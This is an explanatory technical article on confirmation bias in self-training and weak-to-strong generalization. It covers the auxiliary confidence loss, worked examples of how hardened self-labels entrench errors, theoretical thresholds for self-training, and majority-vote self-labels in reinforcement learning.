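# Confirmation bias in strong students trained on their own confident predictions

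## Training on one's own predictions, and what can go wrong

In machine learning, confirmation bias is the tendency of a model trained on its own predictions to keep the mistakes in them, and often to grow more confident in those mistakes. It can arise wherever correct labels are scarce and a model's own predictions are used in their place. One example is weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable model's imperfect labels. A well-known technique for this kind of training mixes the capable model's own predictions into its training targets.

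The older and simpler setting is self-training. Zhu's *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, last revised in 2007, describes the usual loop. A classifier learns from a small labelled set and then predicts labels for a large unlabelled one. It adds its most confident predictions to the training set as if a person had supplied them, trains again, and repeats the process. Newer work, such as the survey *Self-Training* (2022), calls these predicted labels pseudo-labels and keeps only those above a confidence threshold. "Self-label" is a plainer word for the same thing.

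One of Zhu's examples is a 1995 program by David Yarowsky that decided whether "plant" in a sentence meant a living organism or a factory. Suppose (the details here are invented) that ten labelled sentences have taught such a classifier to associate "growth" with organisms and "workers" with factories. Given the unlabelled sentence "Growth at the plant slowed after the night shift ended", it assigns 92% to "organism". That is above the threshold, so the sentence enters the training set with the wrong label. In the next round, "night shift" counts as slight evidence for an organism, and other sentences about night shifts become a little more likely to be mislabelled too. No later step checks the label against the truth. Zhu remarks that "one can imagine" a mistake reinforcing itself like this, and adds that some algorithms remove a self-labelled example if confidence in it later drops, though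 this doesn't remove mistakes in which confidence stays high.

### The name

Zhu had no name for the problem. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, called it "confirmation bias" while working on image classifiers that generate some of their own targets. They warned that if the generated targets count for too much against the real labels, the network stops learning new information. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, defined the term more narrowly, as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels, and noted that other researchers call it "noise accumulation". The two usages are broadly compatible, because a network that has fitted its own wrong labels with high confidence is also hard to correct.

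The term "confirmation bias" comes from psychology, where it refers to how people gather and interpret evidence. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, learned that they obeyed a hidden rule, and proposed further triples to work out the rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Participants whose first announced rule was correct had tried an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announced rule was wrong. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of this task on eleven language models and found the same tendency to favor triples that fitted the current guess. Prompting the models to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average rate at which they discovered the rule from 42% to 56%.

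The failure in Wason's task differs from the one in self-training because the model in Wason's task chooses which evidence to ask for and receives true feedback. In self-training, the examples stay the same whatever the model predicts, but its wrong predictions become training targets. Prompting the model to look for counterexamples does not correct a target that is already wrong.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

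Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied self-labels to a problem in AI safety. Developers steer current models with human judgements of their output, which works when people can tell good output from bad. If future models produce work too complex for people to check, their judgements will contain many errors. The OpenAI team studied an analogous situation in which a small model takes the place of the human.

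Their main experiments used 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no problems, roughly "is this the right answer to this question?". They split each dataset's training data in half and trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels of the first half. Its predicted probabilities on the second half were the weak labels. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on only those weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels and used that version's accuracy as the ceiling.

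It is not obvious that the student should end up better than its supervisor, since the training objective rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels. The hope is that the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so that the weak labels only have to indicate which task it should perform. Burns and colleagues measured how far this goes with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

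$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that matches its supervisor, 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling, and negative for a student that falls below its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives an example with science questions from the SciQ dataset. The supervisor, based on GPT-2, answered 64.7% of the test questions correctly. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 77.9% after ordinary training on the weak labels, and the ceiling was 93.4%. The student therefore gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 46%.

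The baseline matters when comparing papers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports Recovery, which resembles PGR but starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's. The two can differ greatly. In one run, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student went from 73.8% to 74.7% accuracy after training on randomly chosen weak labels, while training on correct labels took it to 81.2%. Recovery was therefore 12%. The supervisor's accuracy was only 43.1%, so PGR for the same run was 83%, nearly all of it due to the student's accuracy before training.

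PGR also does not show which questions the student still gets wrong. The SciQ student missed 22.1% of its test questions, and its PGR is the same whether it copied those mistakes from the supervisor or made them independently.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues worried that the student would copy its supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Their experiments used limited data but still showed signs of imitation. Students often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall before it had gone through the data once.

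Their remedy was an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the weak label. For an input $x$, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha \cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, also a probability. CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how far a prediction lies from its target. For a target $y$ it equals $-[\,y\log f + (1-y)\log(1-f)\,]$, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. The self-label $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction after hardening, which makes it 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The self-label weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts.

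Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two parts collapse into one:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

This second version is easier to reason with because it shows that the student trains towards a single number, a weighted average of the weak label and the self-label. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.7, and the threshold is below 0.7, then the self-label is 1. The mixed target is 0.6 with $\alpha$ at 0.5, and 0.8 with $\alpha$ at 0.75. A student prediction of 0.95 would have produced the same targets, because hardening turns both 0.7 and 0.95 into 1 and so discards how confident the student was.

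Burns and colleagues increased $\alpha$ linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. At the start of this warm-up, the target depends only on the weak labels. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the self-label determines which side of one half the mixed target falls on, however confident the weak label is. The one exception is that a weak label of exactly 0 or 1 can produce a tie at $\alpha = 0.5$. In a run of 1,000 steps with a maximum of 0.75, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 at about step 133.

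The team also reset the threshold $t$ for each batch so that exactly half of the examples received the self-label 1. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest student predictions become "yes" and the other 16 become "no". The team used half because the datasets had about equal numbers of each answer. But individual batches vary, and if one contains 19 questions whose correct answer is "yes", at least three of them get the wrong self-label no matter how good the student is. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped markedly in a few. When classes are unbalanced, they recommend estimating the proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions, and they consider balancing practical only when there are few classes. Lang and colleagues later describe the loss more simply, with $\alpha$ as a fixed weight, usually 0.5.

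This arrangement lacks two safeguards present in the loop that Zhu described. The word-sense classifier kept its ten correctly labelled sentences through every round, but the student has no verified labels. The older loop also admitted only confident predictions, while the student labels every example in the batch, including those on which it is close to guessing. The weak label limits how far the student can follow its own predictions, and its share of the target shrinks to a half or a quarter.

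With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it helped little or did harm in some other settings. In later work, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to select which weak labels to keep, based on the supervisor's internal activations. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the selected labels did as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, and better in one.

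In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents at Anthropic work on the problem. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. With small models, the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Another of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, still relies on self-labels, recomputing the training labels twice with the help of the student's own predictions. When the researchers tried that method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They attributed this to the signal they had extracted from the base model, which was too weak to correct many labels, and suspected that a better way of extracting it might exist.

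### Whose error is it?

When the two models disagree, the auxiliary confidence loss helps the student keep its own answer, whether or not that answer is right, because the loss has no access to the correct answer. In the worked example above, a weak label of 0.2 and a student prediction of 0.7 gave a target of 0.8, regardless of which answer was correct. That target keeps the student from learning the supervisor's mistake if the correct answer is "yes", but it replaces a good label with a bad one if the correct answer is "no".

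The table separates errors by who makes them. Its percentages are for a hypothetical student that is right on 80% of questions and a supervisor that is right on 70%, with independent mistakes. Both are right on the remaining 56%.

| Kind of error | Student | Supervisor | Share of questions | What the self-label does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own error | wrong | right | 14% | opposes a correct weak label |
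| Supervisor error | right | wrong | 24% | opposes a wrong weak label |
| Shared error | wrong | wrong | 6% | reinforces a wrong weak label |

The case for the loss rests on the second row. Confirmation bias can occur in the first and third rows. An own or shared error becomes an entrenched error if training on it causes the student to keep making it or to become more confident in it. An error that remains at the end of a run does not by itself show entrenchment, because the student may simply lack the knowledge to answer correctly and would have made the same error without self-labels.

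Assuming that the student's and supervisor's errors are independent is probably too optimistic. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and finds that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. With the two accuracies held fixed, every percentage point added to the shared errors removes one from the student's own errors and one from the supervisor's. If the shared errors in the table doubled to 12%, own errors would fall to 8% and supervisor errors to 18%. The student would then have fewer supervisor mistakes to avoid, and both parts of the target would be wrong on twice as many questions. This fits the paper's finding that, across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak-to-strong training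 on the tasks where they differed more from their supervisors.

When the weak model and the student both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer. With more options, they can give different wrong answers, and the weak label then still pushes the student somewhat away from its own mistake, though not towards the correct answer.

Errors also move between rows during a run. If a student starts with the right answer and then learns to copy the supervisor's wrong one, the supervisor's error becomes a shared error. From then on, the student's self-label supports the mistake that the confidence term was meant to keep out.

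## How a wrong answer becomes fixed, step by step

Whether a student keeps or loses a wrong answer depends on where the mixed target lies. The calculation below uses simple algebra to show this for a single question. It applies the loss formula to invented numbers, not experimental data, and assumes that nothing else in the training data affects the answer.

### One question in isolation

The student's network produces a real number called a logit, $z$, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability, $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 0.85 gives 0.7. Training moves the logit against the gradient of the loss, which for cross-entropy is the prediction minus the target:

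$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = f - y, \qquad y = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha s$$

Here $w$ is the weak label and $s$ is the self-label, 0 or 1. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding expression for any number of classes. Training pushes a prediction down if it is above the target and up if it is below, and stops pushing when the two are equal.

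If a student's self-label is 1, its prediction therefore moves toward $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha$. If that value is above the threshold $t$, the self-label stays 1 and the prediction settles there. If it is below $t$, the prediction eventually falls below the threshold, the self-label flips to 0, and the target drops to $(1-\alpha)w$.

Suppose the correct answer is "no" (0), the weak label is 0.1, the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and $t$ is 0.5. The student's prediction is an own error.

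| Self-label weight $\alpha$ | First target | First push on the logit | Where the student settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | down, 0.42 | 0.08: corrected |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | down, 0.15 | 0.55: wrong, less confident |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | up, 0.075 | 0.775: wrong, more confident |

In the first row, with a learning rate of 1, the prediction falls from 0.70 to 0.61, 0.53 and 0.46. At 0.46 the self-label switches to "no" and starts to reinforce the correction, so the student ends up giving "no" a slightly higher probability than its supervisor did.

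The middle row counts as an entrenched error even though the student's confidence in the wrong answer falls from 0.7 to 0.55. The confidence falls no further, and weak labels alone would have lowered it to 0.1, so the self-label keeps the answer wrong. With these numbers, the student keeps the wrong answer at any $\alpha$ above 0.44 and becomes more confident in it at any $\alpha$ above 0.67.

When the supervisor makes the same error as the student, the weak label also pushes the student toward the wrong answer. If the weak label were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the target at $\alpha = 0.5$ would be 0.9, and the student would become more confident in the wrong answer than the supervisor. The same can happen to a student that starts out right. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3, while the weak label is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The first target is 0.64. Once the prediction rises above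 0.5, the self-label flips to 1 and the target rises to 0.84.

### When both answers are stable

For some weak labels, a student that starts on "yes" stays on "yes" and a student that starts on "no" stays on "no". Both answers are stable when the upper resting point lies above the threshold and the lower one lies below it:

$$\frac{t-\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;<\; w \;<\; \frac{t}{1-\alpha}$$

With $t = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this covers only weak labels between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, the weak label decides the outcome regardless of the student's initial prediction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range covers every weak label strictly between 0 and 1. Even a weak label of 0.001 leaves a student that started on "yes" at 0.5005, which is still on the wrong side of the threshold.

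The same algebra applies when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong. If the truth in the example had been "yes", every number in the table would be the same, but an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would have overturned a correct answer and 0.75 would have strengthened it. For a given weak label and starting prediction, there is no way to protect the student's answer when it is right without also protecting it when it is wrong.

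The supervisor's confidence helps somewhat to tell the two cases apart. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 90% were right about 90% of the time. A student that is right on 80% of questions, with errors independent of the supervisor's, is right 73% of the time when it disagrees with a calibrated weak label of 0.4, but only 31% of the time when it disagrees with one of 0.1. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 lets the student keep its answer against the first label but not the second, while an $\alpha$ of 0.5 lets it keep its answer against both.

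### The part that hardening plays

The mixed target predates weak-to-strong training. Reed, Lee and colleagues used it on image datasets with wrong or missing labels in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), and warned that too much skepticism towards the labels could produce a "delusional agent". They tried both hardened self-labels and soft ones, which keep the model's predicted probabilities unchanged.

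Soft self-labels behave quite differently in the calculation. If training treats the soft self-label as a fixed number at each step, the gradient becomes

$$f - \big[(1-\alpha)w + \alpha f\big] = (1-\alpha)(f-w)$$

and the student settles at the weak label for any $\alpha$ below 1. The self-label slows the student down but gives it no second resting place.

Reed and colleagues and EleutherAI, a research group that replicated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models, both point out that if the gradient also passes through the soft self-label, the extra term becomes a penalty on the student's entropy (its uncertainty). This penalty also pushes predictions away from one half, but less forcefully. In the running example with $\alpha = 0.75$, the weak label pulls the logit down by 0.15 and the entropy penalty pushes it up by 0.13. The error therefore shrinks slowly until the prediction flips,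 whereas the hardened version would have made the error grow.

Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. In the example, this target is 0.21. It falls as the student's prediction falls, so an isolated student always ends up agreeing with the supervisor. This variant beat ordinary training on two language tasks in preliminary experiments but did worse than the hardened loss.

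Reed and colleagues' results suggest that soft self-labels are not a safer way to get the same benefit as hardened ones. On a dataset of facial expressions, accuracy was 85.3% without self-labels, 85.6% with soft ones and 86.8% with hardened ones. Rounding allows a prediction to survive a contrary label, which is useful when the label is wrong.

The weak label limits how confident an entrenched error can become. With $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, the logit stops at 1.24. Ordinary self-training on unlabelled data has no weak label, so the target is 1, the gradient never reaches zero and the logit keeps rising throughout training. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) reports that in image classifiers, the largest logits for wrongly predicted classes rose from about 7.5 with labelled images only to nearly 12.5 with self-labels from FixMatch, a widely used self-training method. Logits for correct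 classes also grew, so a higher logit was no better evidence that the answer was right.

### A thousand questions

A method that entrenches errors can still raise accuracy. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the two models' answers fall out as follows:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 600 | 200 |
| **Student wrong** | 100 | 100 |

A student that copied its supervisor would get 700 of 1,000 answers right. If the student's own answer prevails whenever the two disagree, it gets 800 right, but training also reinforces its 200 wrong answers. The supervisor makes the same mistake in half of those cases and is right in the other half.

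To see where the ten points come from, write $a$ for the share of questions that both models get right, $b$ for the share that only the student gets right, and $c$ for the share that only the supervisor gets right. Letting the student prevail gains $b$ and loses $c$. Student accuracy is $a+b$ and supervisor accuracy is $a+c$, so

$$\text{net gain} = b - c = (a+b) - (a+c) = \text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}$$

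The net gain doesn't depend on how much the two models' errors overlap. The earlier table, which assumed independent errors at the same two accuracies, also shows a net gain of 100 questions in every 1,000. The number of reinforced errors doesn't depend on the overlap either, since it is the number of questions the student gets wrong. The rule also gives a net loss whenever the student is less accurate than the other model.

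The gain is relative to a student that imitates its supervisor. A student that keeps all its own answers learns nothing new about these questions, and its 800 correct answers are the ones it started with.

Under this rule, a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence of a gain. In the table, the models disagree on 300 questions and the gain is 100. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) prove that the student's loss falls below the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement, which looks like a much better guarantee. They measure loss by cross-entropy and disagreement by a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so their numbers can't be compared directly with counts of answers. More importantly, the proof assumes that the student can learn the correct function (realizability) and that it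 can also learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn (convexity).

The student in their theorem also trains only on the weak labels, not on self-labels. It disagrees with the supervisor when no function available to it fits those labels exactly. Because the correct function is available, this disagreement tends to move the student towards the correct answer. Raising $\alpha$ creates disagreement in a different way, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same benefit. The earlier *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) covers only regression and notes that classification seems to need additional regularization and error terms.

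In actual training runs, neither model prevails completely. Goel and colleagues trained students with the auxiliary confidence loss on 15 datasets, using 12 pairs of models. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels were each right. Their average accuracies imply that, of every 1,000 test questions, both were right on 763, only the strong copy on 100, only the supervisor on 29, and neither on 108.

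The student trained on weak labels followed the supervisor on 42% of the questions that only the supervisor had answered correctly, and on 28% of those that only the strong copy had answered correctly. On the training questions, these figures were 59% and 44%. The student therefore sided with the supervisor more often when the supervisor was right, which the net-gain rule does not assume. However, the strong copy is only a stand-in for the student's own initial beliefs, so its errors are not exactly own errors in the sense used here.

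The comparison also depends on when the student's accuracy is measured. Before training on weak labels, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and the supervisors 79.2%. From those figures, the rule predicts a loss of about four points if the student's answers prevail. The trained students instead reached 82.5%, more than three points above their supervisors, probably because they learned from the weak labels while $\alpha$ was still low. If so, the rule should use the student's accuracy when the self-labels start to decide the target, which can be well above its accuracy before training.

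Training also made the student worse in some cases where it was already more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues dropped three weaker supervisors from their analysis because this happened on some tasks. The rule would have favored keeping the student's answers on those tasks, but the mixture evidently did not keep enough of them.

### Shared weights

The largest simplification in the one-question calculation is the isolation. All questions share the same network weights, so a training step on one question changes the predictions on others. A doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), studies this influence one step at a time. For a yes-or-no classifier, the change in the logit of question $o$ after a small step on question $u$ is approximately

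$$\Delta z_o \approx -\eta\, K_{ou}\,(f_u - y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K_{ou}$ measures how similarly the two logits depend on the weights. The last factor is the familiar prediction minus target, but for the other question.

This can correct an answer that would stay wrong if the student trained on that question alone. Suppose the student's own error at $\alpha = 0.5$, which settled at 0.55, is joined by a similar question whose correct answer is also "no". The new question's weak label is also 0.1, but the student gives "yes" only 0.4, so its answer is right. $K$ is 1 between a question and itself and 0.5 between the two questions, and the learning rate is 1. The new question's target is 0.05, and training towards it lowers the wrong prediction below 0.55, to 0.507. The new question is by then most of the way to its target, so its effect weakens and the wrong prediction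 returns to 0.55. With two such neighbours instead of one, the wrong prediction falls below 0.5 on the third step, which flips the self-label to "no" and corrects the error.

Liu and colleagues observed a similar race in an image classifier after randomly changing 40% of the training labels. At first, the network predicted the true class for many mislabelled images, because the correctly labelled majority dominated the gradient. As the network learned the correctly labelled images, their contribution to the gradient shrank, and it went on to memorize the wrong labels.

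Shared weights probably also explain a result that the isolated calculation gets wrong. On handwritten digits, Reed and colleagues' hardened method made the network considerably more robust to wrong labels, and it worked best at a setting equivalent to $\alpha = 0.2$. Each training label named a single digit, and in the isolated calculation such a label always wins at that setting, so every mislabelled digit should end up with its wrong label. Their explanation for the robustness is that a wrong label tends to conflict with what the network has learned from similar images.

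A wrong target on one question can just as easily pull similar questions towards the wrong answer. If the student has learned something incorrectly, it will probably make the same mistake on many related questions, and its self-labels for them will reinforce one another. The weak labels may not help much. Burns and colleagues note that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question, which makes them harder to deal with than uniform label noise. Random label errors tend to cancel out across similar examples, but a supervisor that makes the same mistake throughout one kind of question supplies a whole group of wrong labels that agree.

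### A threshold that moves

The calculation also held $t$ at 0.5, whereas Burns and colleagues reset it for every batch so that half of the examples lie above it. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and used the median of the latest 32 predictions. The threshold can then differ from the 0.5 that separates "yes" from "no" in the student's answer. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.4. If the threshold drops to 0.3, the student's self-label is 1. With a weak label of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.55, which favors "yes" even though both models correctly favored "no".

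A moving threshold can also correct an error that a fixed threshold would preserve. Suppose the student's own error, at 0.55, is in a batch with 31 other questions, all of which the student answers correctly and with more confidence. The error then lies above every "no" and below every "yes". It receives the self-label 1 only if at most 15 of the other 31 answers are "yes", and if the two answers are equally common, the chance is exactly one half. Across many batches, its target is sometimes 0.55 and sometimes 0.05, with an average of 0.30, which is low enough to correct the error. A correct answer that a confident, mistaken supervisor contradicts has the same position in the batch, and the student loses it in the same way.

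## Checking whether the student starts accurate enough

A student's predictions on similar questions can correct a mistake or spread it, depending on how many of those questions the student already gets right. The net-gain rule compares the student's starting accuracy with its supervisor's. Theoretical work on self-training mostly studies a harder case, in which the supervisor's labels are used only in an initial round of training and the model then learns from its own labels alone, as if $\alpha$ were 1. After that first round, only the model's other predictions can correct a mistake.

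### Unlearning an irrelevant feature

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied classifiers that rely partly on an irrelevant feature. In one experiment, hair color predicted gender perfectly in the labelled photographs of celebrities but not in the unlabelled ones. A network trained to predict gender from the labelled photographs therefore learned to rely partly on hair color. Self-training on the unlabelled photographs could weaken or strengthen that reliance.

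The theory concerns a linear classifier with the score $t = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$. The sign of $t$ is the answer and its size is the confidence. The features in $x_1$ are useful, while those in $x_2$ are random noise in the unlabelled data, unrelated to the label. Training minimizes the average of $e^{-|t|}$ over the unlabelled examples, a stand-in for entropy that falls as scores move away from zero in either direction.

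Minimizing the stand-in for entropy is equivalent to self-labelling each example with the sign $y$ of its current score $t$, taking one gradient step on $e^{-yt}$, and then relabelling. Because $y$ is the sign of $t$, $yt$ equals $|t|$, and the two losses have the same gradient at every step. The equivalence requires relabelling after each step, which the auxiliary confidence loss also does. It doesn't hold for exact entropy, which explains why the entropy penalty in the earlier one-question example let an error shrink while the hardened self-label made it grow.

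Whether training removes the irrelevant feature depends on how much the useful features contribute to the score. Suppose the irrelevant feature adds 1 or −1 to the score with equal probability.

| Contribution of useful features | Average loss with the irrelevant feature | Loss without it | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 | reduces reliance on it |
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | increases reliance on it |

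When the useful features already determine the answer, the irrelevant feature only adds noise. Noise that lowers confidence increases the loss more than noise that raises confidence reduces it, so training shrinks the irrelevant feature's weight. But if the useful features contribute nothing, the irrelevant feature is the only source of confidence, and training increases its weight.

Chen and colleagues give two examples of failure. In the first, the classifier ignores the useful features entirely, so every example resembles the bottom row of the table. They consider this unlikely in practice, since such a classifier would have very poor accuracy. The second is more worrying because the classifier looks good at the start. It answers most examples correctly and with extreme confidence, and is unsure about a small group. The confident majority has almost no influence on training because the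 gradient is proportional to $e^{-|t|}$, which is 0.61 at a score of 0.5 and 0.00005 at a score of 10. The uncertain minority therefore determines how the irrelevant feature's weight changes, and that weight grows.

Their main theorem excludes both cases by assumption. The useful features must form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and a density that changes smoothly, so that the classifier is only moderately confident on some examples. The starting classifier must put substantial weight on the useful features and have a low average loss, and the irrelevant features must add little variance to its score. The limit on the loss depends on the size of the smallest cluster, and is ten times lower when that cluster contains 2% of the examples than when it contains 20%. Under these conditions, self-training drives the weight on the irrelevant features towards zero. The theorem doesn't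 bound the final accuracy, but a companion result does for a simpler Gaussian case, where the classifier converges to the best possible one.

To test whether the starting classifier has to be reasonably accurate, Chen and colleagues colored images of handwritten digits. When color matched the digit in 95% of the labelled images, a small network started at 82% accuracy on images with unrelated colors, and self-training raised this to 91%. When color matched in 97% of them, the network started at 72% and self-training lowered it to 67%. For this task, the starting accuracy needed for self-training to help seems to be between 72% and 82%. But the network that started with lower accuracy had also learned from a stronger color pattern, so its low accuracy, its reliance on color, or both could explain the decline.

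Even successful runs make some correct predictions wrong. With the digits grouped into two classes, self-training raised accuracy from 94% to 96%. It corrected 349 wrong predictions on the 10,000 test images but spoiled 86 correct ones. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, describe how this can happen in a simple Gaussian model. As the classifier's boundary rotates towards the best position, some examples that were on the correct side end up on the wrong side.

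### Thresholds from theory

A more explicit threshold comes from Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. Their data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, centred at equal distances on either side of the origin. A linear classifier labels a fresh batch of points, takes one gradient step towards its own labels, rescales its weights to length 1 and repeats. If its starting error is at most

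$$C_{\text{err}} = \frac{R^2}{72\, C_\ell\, U'}$$

then it comes as close as desired to the best possible classifier, given enough unlabelled points. $C_\ell$ depends on the loss function and is 1 for the exponential loss. $R$ and $U'$ describe how much of each cloud lies near its centre: in any two-dimensional projection, the density must be at least $1/U'$ everywhere within distance $R$.

The threshold on the starting classifier's error does not depend on the final accuracy required. Labelled examples are needed only to get below it, and unlabelled examples can then reduce the error to the required level. But the threshold is very low. For Gaussian clouds and the exponential loss, the most favorable choice of $R$ gives 0.117/72, or about 0.16%. The starting classifier, which the title calls a "weak learner", would therefore have to be right on more than 99.8% of examples before self-training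 began. No classifier can achieve this unless the cloud centres lie at least 2.9 standard deviations from the boundary. Starting below the threshold is sufficient for the proof, but the proof doesn't show that self-training fails from a worse start.

Self-training can succeed even when the student starts with low accuracy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) derives a formula for how a round of self-training changes a linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds. One of its settings has 400 dimensions, 20 labelled examples, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 around class centres one unit from the optimal boundary. According to the formula, the classifier starts at 65% accuracy, and the best possible is 91%. The table shows the effect of one round, with and without a confidence cut-off that rejects examples within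 0.5 units of the current boundary.

| | No cut-off | Cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled examples accepted | 100% | 53% |
| Wrong self-labels among those accepted | 35% | 28% |
| Accuracy after one round on 400 unlabelled examples | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy after one round on unlimited unlabelled examples | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Unlabelled examples needed for any improvement | about 110 | about 90 |

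More than a third of the self-labels are wrong, yet training on them helps because the correct ones outweigh them in the average. The cut-off makes the self-labels cleaner but discards almost half of the data, so it gives a modest gain when unlabelled examples are scarce and none when they are unlimited. It also needs a reasonable classifier to start from, because when the starting direction is poor, distance from the boundary is a weaker sign that a label is right.

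The result also depends on using new data. In Oymak and Gulcu's experiments, three rounds, each with fresh unlabelled examples, did noticeably better than 20 rounds on the same examples. They attribute the difference to confirmation bias, since reusing the data can leave the classifier at a poor solution that reproduces its own labels.

On other data, self-training can be useless however accurate the student is at the start. Oymak and Gulcu prove this for one distribution with no gap between the classes, where examples can lie arbitrarily close to the ideal boundary. Least-squares training on self-labels then returns the starting classifier multiplied by a constant, so every label stays the same, whatever the cut-off or amount of data. Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping after a single gradient step, restores the improvement.

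They also point out that a model can reduce its self-training loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which raises its confidence without changing any of its answers. So a falling loss or rising confidence is not evidence that the model is learning anything from the self-labels. And if some property other than the intended one divides the data more cleanly, training on self-labels alone will favor that property.

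These theorems cover linear classifiers and tidy clusters, and the accuracies they require differ by more than 30 percentage points even for Gaussian clouds. Their accuracy figures don't carry over to a language model, but where the errors lie still matters. Training can work even if the starting model is wrong about many examples, as long as the errors are scattered near its decision boundary, but a smaller number of errors that follow an irrelevant feature can grow.

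### Majority votes as self-labels

When a language model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, it doesn't produce a single yes-or-no probability that training could round, so a common substitute is the majority-vote self-label. The model generates several solutions, the training program takes the most frequent final answer as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the solutions that reached it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method along with rewards for low entropy or high confidence, and concludes that all of these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has.

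For majority voting, the effect of one update has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. If an update reached the exact optimum for the current vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and shrinks the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 35% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$, one full update raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the correct one to 21%. A second takes them to 83% and 10%. This happens even though the correct answer started only five points behind, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer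 is correct. Actual updates move the probabilities only part of the way in the same direction.

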